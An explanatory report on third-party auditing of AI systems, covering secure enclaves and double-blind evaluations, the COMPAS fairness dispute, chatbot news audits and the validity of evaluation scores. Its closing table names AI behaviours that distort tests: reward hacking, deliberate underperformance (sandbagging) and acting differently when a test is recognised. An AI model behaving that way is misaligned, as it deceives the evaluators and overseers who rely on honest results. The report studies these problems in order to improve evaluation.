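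There are decent reasons to keep models without safeguards away from most newsrooms, which rarely have the secure computers or specialist staff to contain them. Journalists would also have trouble accepting the usual terms of access, since letting a company approve stories before publication gives up much of a newspaper's independence.

Most reporting on chatbots has little need for unfiltered access, because it concerns the product with its safeguards on. But if a company claims that its closed model has no knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, a newspaper can't check that on its own and has to rely on evaluators the company has given access.

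## Structured access: deeper study under control

Structured access lets an evaluator study a closed model in depth without getting a copy of it. The company uses technical, legal or physical controls to protect the model and its secrets. These controls can govern how deeply she examines the model, which documents she reads and how long she has.

The researcher Toby Shevlane defined structured access in 2022 as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user" that prevents harmful use and stops the user from escaping the restrictions by altering or copying the system. He was writing about how companies should release powerful models to users of any kind, and an ordinary commercial API fits his definition. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager applied the idea to outside research and asked what access researchers needed.

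### What researchers needed

Bucknall and Trager sorted 66 AI safety papers by the access each relied on, and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 studied only models that the researchers had internal access to. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while ten used openly available models and five used an API. The sample leans toward industry because it began with papers from five AI organizations. It also leaves out any study that researchers dropped because they couldn't get access.

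The interviews partly fill that gap. Seven researchers, all at universities, said they often chose projects based on the access they had. Eight complained that they lacked information about the models. In one published case, an author attributed a model's odd behavior to a particular training method, then learned from credible sources that the developer had not used it.

The access researchers needed varied a great deal by field. Many evaluations required only the ability to send large numbers of prompts automatically, but researchers who study a model's inner workings needed nearly every kind of access. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build "research APIs" that offer output probabilities, fine-tuning, better information about each model, and families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. They also recommended keeping old model versions available so that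 others could repeat a test.

They left out access to a model's internals, which they considered too sensitive while the methods for using it were immature. The omission now looks dated, because the highest access level that Charnock and colleagues proposed in 2026 includes activations and gradients.

### Running the analysis on the owner's servers

With a research API, the model stays on the company's computers. The evaluator sends a prompt and says what she wants back, or submits a piece of analysis code. The company's server runs the model and the analysis, then returns the result. The sycophancy check that trains a small program on a model's activations could run this way. Bucknall and Trager point out that the researcher may not need to see the activation values herself.

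Writing code for a system one cannot see is awkward. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a solution from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. The company being audited provides a mock system with mock data, and the auditor develops her code on it. The company then runs the finished code on the real system and lets her download the results.

The API protects the model from simple copying, but not necessarily from reconstruction. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its design, and Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximate the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The API doesn't protect the evaluator, because the company can read her prompts, and her test is spoiled if they enter the next model's training data.

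### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses a key derived from them to sign a fingerprint of the software running inside the enclave, and outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. This check is called attestation.

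*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an evaluator and a company can use an enclave to keep secrets from each other. One of them starts the enclave on a rented machine, and both check that it is running the software they agreed on. The company uploads its model, the evaluator uploads her questions, and each submits the code it wants to run. Either side may hide proprietary parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved operations, which cannot send data out. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to whichever side they agreed should get it, and shuts down.

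*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. The participants used no secret material, substituting GPT-2, an old public model, for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's confidential tests. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Transferring the files and running the test took just over one minute, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing what to run.

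In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight proprietary model well behind Google's best by then. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the approach to keeping exam questions from a student. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with hazard prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

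The procedure worked, but Trask and colleagues, who come from the organizations involved, published no scores, so the public learned nothing from the pilot about how safe the model is. They acknowledge that AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect, because replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open components would have taken too much engineering, and that Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google for part of what the enclave was meant to guarantee.

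The model ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many, and according to the 2024 rehearsal's account, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. Legal agreements and code review also took more effort than the computing. AVERI ran only a black-box test, sending prompts and grading the answers, though an enclave could in principle run white-box analysis too.

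### Proofs, reading rooms and contracts

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, run an agreed test, and release the score with a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. Anyone could check the proof. Similar methods could support claims about training data. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. A valid proof would confirm only that the company did the calculation correctly, so the test itself could still be poor.

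Much company information is poorly suited to queries or proofs. An evaluator may need to read an incident report, notice a reference to an earlier one and ask for that too. Charnock and colleagues suggest on-site reading rooms with escorts and screened visitors, which other industries use routinely. The documents stay in the building, but the evaluator depends on the company to provide the relevant ones.

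*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* outlines an automated alternative, in which a language model processes both parties' confidential inputs inside an enclave and releases only the agreed outputs. Both parties would have to trust the enclave's chip and the model's judgment. They could also experiment on an identical copy beforehand, so a company might learn how to word its documents to get a favorable answer.

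Simpler controls can be used alongside all of these. The company can give the evaluator a temporary account that shuts off on an agreed date and is limited to the files and functions she needs. Logs record what she opened and did. A confidentiality agreement covers what she remembers afterwards and makes her legally liable for a leak, though it cannot prevent one.

### The companies' case

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out how members of the Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, approach outside testing. The Forum supports such testing "in appropriate contexts" as a complement to internal safety work, to confirm a company's results, test its claims by different methods or add expertise the company lacks. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and should show that they can protect sensitive material before receiving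 it. But it accepts that a version with limited safety training may help assessors measure what a model can do.

The companies' most valuable secret is the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and adds that governments and companies increasingly treat the security of weights as a matter of national security. Research APIs and enclaves both protect the weights well, since the evaluator never holds them. It is harder to rule out that an evaluator could reconstruct details of the model from the data it receives. A company could return finished calculations instead of raw activations, but Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how much that would hide. One thought it would still reveal a lot about the model's architecture.

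The Frontier Model Forum also wants to protect methods and training data, and it warns that some replication may be infeasible because the techniques are secret. Blacking out code in an enclave is a promising solution, but the Gemini pilot did not manage to apply it to all of Google's code.

Charnock and colleagues also identify a risk of leakage between rivals. An evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and no software can erase what she has learned. Her employer could assign separate staff to competing clients and bind them by contract. This would be difficult at present because, according to the Forum, few organizations can do the work. Dividing their few specialists among competing clients would leave fewer for each company.

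Some information is hazardous regardless of who owns it. Transcripts of biological tests may name specific pathogens, and the Forum warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help people exploit them. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting what isn't essential to the results and reserving the riskiest reports for evaluators with strong security. But readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the company removed something because it was hazardous or because it was embarrassing. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its sabotage report, which at least let an outsider judge the redactions.

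The last objection is the resources required. The Forum says that repeating a company's tests in full takes substantial time and computing power, and secure access takes further staff time to set up and supervise. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that the parties don't have to negotiate everything each time. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations that it expects to inform voluntary standards, but so far the savings from such measures are mostly hoped for.

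Companies may also be cautious because they fear bad publicity. *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers*, a short online post, argues that a lab does not want headlines about researchers getting its model to do scary things. The Forum does not give this as a reason, but Charnock and colleagues count reputational damage among the risks of deeper access. This is the one risk that enclaves and reading rooms should not remove, because an audit has little point if bad results stay hidden.

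### Three possible gatekeepers

At present, the company nearly always decides which evaluators get access. Harrington and Vermeulen, in their Mozilla-supported report, propose giving this decision to an independent body, and suggest that lawmakers may eventually have to assign it to a regulator.

| Gatekeeper | Who gets in | Who can appeal | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | People it selects, often on subjects it prefers | Rejected applicants have no general right of appeal | Evaluators, within the limits of their contracts |
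| An independent body | Researchers it vets, though the company might keep a veto | Depends on rules nobody has yet agreed | Depends on the same rules |
| A regulator, on the model of Article 40(4) of Europe's Digital Services Act | Researchers who meet the legal conditions | The company, on limited grounds; rejected researchers probably under national law | Researchers, who must make their results freely available |

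An independent body could vet researchers, hand out subsidized API access and authorize deeper study. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest housing it in an existing public institution or having industry fund it. Its effect would depend on who makes the final decision on access. Under an earlier proposal by Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford, a board would review each applicant's goals, ethics statement and requested access, but it would only make recommendations. The developer could still turn the researcher down, though doing so would be more awkward.

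A regulator could compel access, which is the main advantage of the European model. Harrington and Vermeulen think compulsion may be necessary because companies have been reluctant to give even UK AISI access before release. A regulator may not be a good judge of research, however, so the two propose that independent experts advise it on scientific merit. Such experts are scarce, and a law takes years to pass and put into practice.

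Government backing does not guarantee access when companies decide who tests their models. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that when Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, UK AISI was the only non-American body it allowed to assess the model's safety. The institute published its evaluation within a week. A few months later, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before launch.

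### When structure becomes selection

Critics of structured access worry that controls meant to protect a model will end up protecting the company. They argue that a company that chooses its evaluators will tend to favor people it knows and questions it finds acceptable, and that its contracts will limit what those people can say. Harrington and Vermeulen write that developers can prioritize research that matches their own interests or is "less commercially threatening".

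Some evidence suggests that companies favor certain researchers. OpenAI acknowledged that the outside experts who tested GPT-4 before its release leaned toward English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain, and it later recruited more widely. Trask and colleagues, many of them Google employees, write that evaluators who obtain copies of the most advanced models' weights tend to have deep relationships with the models' owners, for example as employees. This doesn't show that companies reject critics for being critical. A company would naturally trust people it has worked with, and outsiders can't compare accepted and rejected applications because the selection process is opaque.

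Companies can narrow the questions researchers study without rejecting any applications. OpenAI and Cohere tell applicants which research areas interest them most, which may influence what people propose. Inflection recruited outside testers in bioengineering because it considered that field high-risk, which was a sensible priority but still one the company chose. Even a double-blind enclave lets the company veto a test, because both sides must approve the code before it runs. Google could therefore have refused AVERI's test, even though it could not read the prompts.

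The concern that structured access could keep auditors silent is the hardest to answer, because the design requires some secrecy. Bucknall and Trager would give the most sensitive model information only to highly trusted researchers who agree not to share it, and they accept that this could limit what those researchers can publish. An auditor bound by such an agreement may be able to report a conclusion but not the facts behind it.

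These objections are mostly to the company's role as gatekeeper rather than to the controls. The same API or enclave would work if a regulator chose the evaluators, and a contract can protect secrets without letting the company edit the findings. Companies could also publish how many applications they reject, and why, without revealing trade secrets.

Structured access is a poor substitute for testing the public product. A company might put a slightly different model behind its research API, so Harrington and Vermeulen advise anyone evaluating a deployed system to use the public interface or the ordinary commercial API.

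## Metrics: what number would count as passing

Auditors have to choose a metric, a defined quantity such as an error rate, to express their results. A system can do well on one metric and badly on another, so two auditors with full access to the same records can reach opposite verdicts. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend.

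### One set of records, two verdicts

In 2016, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, then one of the most widely used risk scores in American courts. ProPublica got two years of scores through a public records request to the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

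The reporters matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted anyone who faced a new charge within two years as a reoffender, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and its maker, Northpointe, labels 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a flag. It had two years of records for 7,214 people, most of them black or white.

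| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders flagged | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders missed | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value: share of flagged people who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the COMPAS score was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. Among those who reoffended, it missed white defendants much more often than black ones.

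Northpointe analyzed ProPublica's data and "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It based its argument on two other measures, one of which was accuracy equity, meaning that the score ranks people equally well in both groups. ProPublica's figures support this. Given a pair of defendants, COMPAS correctly identified which was more likely to reoffend 62.5 percent of the time for white defendants and 62.3 percent for black defendants.

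Northpointe's other measure was predictive parity, which means that a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups. The figures in the last row of the table are close to parity. They mean that 37 percent of the flags on black defendants were wrong, compared with 41 percent of those on white defendants.

The two sides also argued about details. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, the false positive rates were 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white ones, a larger ratio than before. Northpointe objected to which people ProPublica had included when it measured accuracy. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that it had included people with shorter follow-up periods only in an analysis that accounts for time. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later reported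 a processing mistake in the two-year dataset, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. None of this affects the main disagreement, since each side could find its evidence in the same table.

### The arithmetic behind the dispute

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that no better version of COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from an identity that holds for any system that flags people:

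false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the score misses. The identity comes from counting people. The score correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV) / PPV, the number of wrong flags for each right one, gives the share of the group wrongly flagged. Dividing that share by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

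Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. In both, 70 percent of the people the score flags reoffend (PPV = 0.7), and the score misses 40 percent of reoffenders (FNR = 0.4). The groups differ only in their reoffending rates, which are 50 percent and 30 percent.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the score flags | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the score flags | 429 | 257 |
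| People it flags wrongly | 129 | 77 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 25.7% | 11.0% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but the score wrongly flags people in the first group more than twice as often. This can happen even when both groups are treated the same way.

An agency could make the two rates match only by giving up something else. Raising the second group's rate to 25.7 percent, while still catching 180 reoffenders, would mean flagging 180 people wrongly instead of 77, and half of that group's flags would then be wrong. Lowering the first group's rate to 11.0 percent, while keeping 70 percent of flags right, would mean missing 74 percent of its reoffenders. In practice, the conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

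The identity explains much of the gap ProPublica found, but not all of it. If PPV and FNR had been the same for both groups in Broward County, the difference in reoffending rates would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. The rest came from the false negative rates, since 72 percent of black reoffenders scored above ProPublica's cut-off on COMPAS, compared with only 52 percent of white reoffenders. Some gap was therefore unavoidable with equal PPV, but not necessarily one this large.

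### Choosing a fairness metric

Chouldechova's proof rules out satisfying everyone, but it doesn't settle which side was right about COMPAS. A judge with a flagged defendant wants to know how often such flags are right (the PPV), while a defendant who won't reoffend cares more about her chance of being flagged anyway (the false positive rate).

The choice of metric also depends on what officials do with the score. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and considers a simple rule that gives flagged people a longer penalty. If that penalty were 12 months longer, the Broward figures imply that black defendants who don't reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who don't. That gap is a strong reason to look at false positives. If flagged people got job training instead, a wrong flag might benefit them, and the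 auditor should worry more about the people the score misses.

Some metrics suit a particular use better than others. Statistical parity, for example, requires the system to flag the same share of each group. Chouldechova finds this hard to justify for predicting crime but well suited to hiring. New York City's impact ratio applies much the same idea to hiring by comparing groups' selection rates.

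Equal PPV doesn't prove that a score is fair either. ProPublica measured reoffending by new charges, because nobody has a record of every crime. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate how often black people reoffend, and a score can match those records perfectly and still repeat their bias.

An auditor has to choose a metric, but she can make the choice easy to challenge by naming the metric before she sees the results, explaining whose interests it reflects, and publishing the counts behind it. ProPublica printed the number of people in each group whom COMPAS had rightly and wrongly flagged or passed, so anyone could calculate the measure that favored Northpointe. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports the same four counts for its welfare model.

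### Five tests of chatbots on the news

The COMPAS dispute at least involved a single dataset. Audits that test chatbots on the news differ in their questions, judges and definitions of failure, as five from 2025 and 2026 show.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. NewsGuard's August 2025 test used ten false claims, according to TechBriefly (2025). NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbots as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the last two kinds of prompt on the grounds that some real users have agendas. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives the results.

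The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other organizations to test AI assistants on ordinary questions drawn from audiences' searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" (BBC and EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Journalists marked the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for "significant" issues, which for accuracy meant errors that could materially mislead a reader.

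The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University set a much narrower task for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. It gave AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had published the same day in six languages. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) had experts grade the chatbots' short descriptions of sensitive subjects in 15 countries, such as India's caste system.

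| Audit | Prompts | Judges | What counted against a chatbot | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 false claims, each put in three ways, to 10 tools | NewsGuard's researchers | Repeating the claim | 35% of answers |
| BBC and EBU, May–June 2025 | 30 questions to 4 assistants, in 14 languages | 271 journalists | A significant issue with accuracy, sourcing, opinion, editorializing or context | 45% of 2,709 answers |
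| CJR, February 2025 | 200 excerpts to 8 search tools | Tow Center researchers | Misidentifying the article, publisher or link | More than 60% of 1,600 answers |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | 2,100 questions to 6 chatbots | Software | Choosing a wrong option | 95.6% right for the best chatbot; 12% of all 12,600 answers wrong |
| Dragomir and colleagues, 2025 | Neutral prompts on 30 topics to 8 chatbots | Subject and regional experts | Low marks, from 1 to 5, for neutrality, factuality, balance or tone | Chatbot averages from 3.63 to 4.59 |

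### Why the figures cannot be ranked or averaged

These tests give contradictory results about which chatbot to trust. Gemini did worst in the broadcasters' test, with significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, but it came second in the 15-country study, and a version of it came first at Stanford. Grok 3 got 94 percent of the Tow Center's queries wrong, but Grok came first in the 15-country study and Grok 4 got 95 percent of Stanford's questions right. The companies had updated their models between some of the tests, which probably explains part of the discrepancy.

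But the definition of failure can reverse a ranking even within one test. The broadcasters marked Gemini down mainly for sourcing. They found a significant sourcing issue in 72 percent of its answers, counting any answer with no direct sources as having one. Gemini was also the worst of the four assistants at quoting people accurately. On general factual accuracy, though, the counts in the BBC and EBU's appendix put Gemini first, with significant issues in about 14 percent of its answers, against 16 to 20 percent for the other three. Whether Gemini was the least reliable assistant therefore depends on whether the user wants a fact, a quotation or a link to check.

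Auditors also disagree about how to count refusals. The broadcasters left them out of the total. The Tow Center treated a refusal as better than a wrong answer, because it thought a chatbot should decline when it couldn't find the article. Changing how refusals were counted moved GPT-6 Astra's score on biological threats from well below OpenAI's warning threshold to above it.

NewsGuard's figures show how much the definition of failure matters. In its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the "fail rate" combined answers that repeated a false claim (20 percent) with non-responses (5 percent). A month later, its anniversary report emphasized false claims alone, which had risen from 18 to 35 percent in a year. Non-responses had fallen from 31 percent to zero over the same year, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*. By July's definition,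 the fail rate had therefore dropped from 49 to 35 percent. Yet NewsGuard (2025) wrote in its notice announcing the report that the "average fail rate doubles".

The rise in false claims was real and worth reporting, since a false answer usually does more harm than no answer. But the notice called one metric by the name of another, and the two had moved in opposite directions.

Two identical figures may measure different things. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) also reported a rate of 35 percent, but this was the share of 420 determined attempts that got a chatbot to produce harmful content in full. That figure combined results from systems that failed less than 2 percent of the time and others that failed about two-thirds of the time.

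The four failure rates in the table average 38 percent, taking the Tow Center's as 60 percent, but that average doesn't describe any particular product, task or kind of error. The 15-country study can't be included in the average because it had no threshold below which an answer failed.

Comparisons over time need the same care. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods. The chatbots may well have improved since 2025, but the false claims were different, so comparing this result with the earlier 35 percent can't show by how much. The broadcasters' work supports a firmer comparison, because the BBC had run a similar test some months before.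 Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 percent.

### One metric or many

These contradictions are a good reason to want common metrics. If every auditor counted the same thing in the same way, readers could compare chatbots, and a company could not easily dismiss a bad result as a quirk of the method. Common metrics would also make cherry-picking harder. A company that can choose its metric after seeing the results will usually find one it passes, and an auditor who wants a headline can find one the company fails.

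Companies can still cherry-pick results when they all use the same metric. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) cites a study of Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of models, which found that OpenAI, Meta, Google and others had privately tested many variants and released scores for only the best. A rule requiring companies to publish every run would matter as much as agreement on the metric.

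People who prefer domain-specific metrics object that a metric shared across domains treats unequal harms as equal. A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting, while a broken link to a film review wastes a few seconds, yet an overall error rate counts each as one mistake. Weighting errors by severity would help, but someone would have to set the weights, and a hospital, a court and a newsroom would probably want different ones.

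A single target is also easier to game. CJR describes OpenAI research which found that common tests encourage models to guess, because they give no credit for admitting uncertainty. On a question with five options, a blind guess earns 0.2 marks on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Deducting a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer would reduce the average gain from guessing to zero (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0). But a voter asking an open question may lose much more from a wrong answer than a quarter of what she gains from a correct one, so the right penalty again depends on the use.

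Widely used metrics can also look more precise than they are. The 15-country study scores Grok at 4.59 and Gemini at 4.35, but Dragomir and colleagues acknowledge that another panel might have marked neutrality or balance differently, and they give more weight to recurring patterns than to small differences. At Stanford, the top two chatbots were less than one point apart. Suzgun and colleagues warn against reading much into such a small gap because the leader, Gemini 3 Flash, had also written the questions.

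An overall score can also hide poor performance for some users. Average accuracy in the Stanford test was 79 percent in Hindi and at least 89 percent in each of the other five languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) therefore recommends that auditors report results by language, the sources chatbots rely on, and how chatbots handle questions containing a mistake. When the researchers added a false detail to each question, the accuracy of four leading chatbots fell from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent.

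Even that last result takes more than one number to report. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80 percent of the false details but gave the right answer only 55 percent of the time. Grok 4 detected 59 percent and gave the right answer 70 percent of the time, often because its search had found the correct facts anyway. Gemini would be the better choice for a user who wants to learn that she has misremembered something, and Grok for one who only wants the answer.

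Both positions are partly right, and they conflict less than they seem to. Auditors could agree to publish how many answers were right, wrong or missing for each product and language. Specialists in each field could then decide which errors matter most and how many are acceptable. This would not have ended the argument over COMPAS, but it would have made NewsGuard's change of metric immediately obvious.

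### Journalists' attempts at a shared benchmark

News organizations have started to build their own measures. The longest-running is NewsGuard's monthly monitor, which the company calls a standardized benchmark. The method stays much the same, but NewsGuard changes the false claims every month so that it can test chatbots on claims that are still spreading. The chatbots' overall fail rate was 40 percent in June 2025 and 25 percent in July. Chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month, so some of the drop probably came from easier claims. NewsGuard also published only combined results until its anniversary report that September, so readers could not use the monitor to compare chatbots before then.

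In the summer of 2025, researchers at Northwestern University held a workshop with 23 journalists to try to design a benchmark that journalists would use. The participants identified six uses of AI to test: extracting information, searching documents by meaning, summarizing, converting content from one form to another, background research and fact-checking. According to CJR, they found it hard to turn newsroom tasks into general tests because editorial needs vary widely. An open set of test documents would also raise problems of confidentiality and cost.

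CJR suggests that newsrooms also write their own "fail tests" for the tasks they care about, because general scores may not help them. Its example is GPT-5, which OpenAI had advertised as better at visual reasoning. The Tow Center found the model slightly better at working out when, where and by whom a photo was taken, but the investigative group Bellingcat found it significantly worse than an older model at identifying where pictures were taken.

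The BBC and EBU published a toolkit alongside their test that describes what makes a good answer to a news question and lists the kinds of error that need fixing. The toolkit gives other auditors a shared vocabulary. This is a modest step, but two newsrooms can't compare their rates of "sourcing errors" until they mean the same thing by the term.

In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a more ambitious project, asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* publishes the questions and model answers so others can repeat the test. Daily testing reveals when a chatbot answers a question correctly one day and wrongly the next, which a one-time test would miss. Full Fact summarized the overall picture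 as "mixed" instead of giving a score, which is less quotable than 45 percent but probably more accurate. A drawback of publishing the questions is that companies can now train their models on them.

### Where to set the pass mark

None of the five news audits specifies a passing score. The BBC and EBU concluded that assistants were "still not a reliable way" to get the news, but did not say whether significant issues in 20 percent of answers, or in 5 percent, would have been acceptable.

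ProPublica quotes a rule of thumb from Northpointe's 2009 study that a score's accuracy is satisfactory if it ranks pairs of people correctly at least 70 percent of the time. Northpointe's study had found 68 percent for COMPAS, and ProPublica's best figure was 66 percent. COMPAS therefore fell slightly short by either side's measurement, though the argument about racial bias drew far more attention. The rule was only a convention. It did not account for how much a wrong flag harms a defendant or how well a judge would do without the score.

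A more useful pass mark would be the performance of whatever people would use instead. The Tow Center chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results, so a chatbot that failed did worse than a free alternative. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that chatbots handled NPR's propaganda questions better than search engines did.

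In the 15-country study, experts wrote a short reference text on each topic, and some evaluators graded those texts too, but the published results include only the chatbots' marks. Without the human marks, a reader can't tell whether a specialist would score higher or lower than 4.1 out of 5. Amsterdam, by contrast, measured its welfare model against its own caseworkers.

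## Validity: whether a score describes the system in use

A pass mark is of little use if the score describes a different system from the one people use. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its publisher says it measures. For AI systems, it depends on more than the model, because the same model can score very differently in another harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control software it uses to carry out a task), when allowed more text and attempts, or a month later.

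OpenAI made this the main argument of its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators. OpenAI has a stake in the argument, since a company that dislikes an audit can always say the auditor used the wrong setup, much as Meta did after the 2024 election test. But much of the guidance would raise the measured abilities of OpenAI's own models, including dangerous abilities, and evaluators' reports largely support the guidance.

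| Problem | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | A poor harness or small budget holds the model back | Ability looks too low |
| Refusals | The model declines the task | Ability looks too low |
| Contamination | The model has seen the answers, or can look them up | Ability looks too high |
| Broken tasks | A task is unsolvable, wrongly marked or gives away its answer | Usually too low, sometimes too high |
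| Reward hacking | The model gets credit through a shortcut | Ability looks too high |
| Sandbagging | The model does badly on purpose | Ability looks too low |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognizes the test and may behave differently | Conduct may look too good |
| Product updates | The company changes the system after the test | Either |

### Harness and budget

Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of, and it includes choosing a harness. On a long task, a model can run out of room for the record of its work. Some harnesses deal with this by compaction, which keeps the parts of the record that matter for the task. GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on OpenAI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack), so an evaluator who left it out would have underestimated the model.

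The token budget can matter as much. When UK AISI raised the limit on its cyber range from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI advises evaluators to describe such a score as performance under a given harness and budget, not as the most the model can do.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a broader experiment with the security firm Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI set a limit of 50 million tokens, and Irregular set a limit of 1,000 turns. The newer models made better use of the extra budget. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

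Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. UK AISI gives the example of a model that goes from 5 percent at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million. That is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. A single run cost the institute only about $10 on average, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each. The finding may be specific to hacking, since METR's results suggest that some software tasks do not benefit from larger budgets in the same way.

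The number of attempts is part of the budget too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7 percent with one attempt and 90.5 percent when one success in five attempts was enough. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the lower one to someone who needs the first attempt to work. Irregular suggests also reporting the cost per success. If an attempt costs $10 and works once in ten tries, each success costs $100, which a criminal might be willing to pay.

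A larger token budget can make models harder to compare. For some comparisons, UK AISI deliberately uses a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. This understates what the models can do, but without the limit they succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate the measure it wants to compare.

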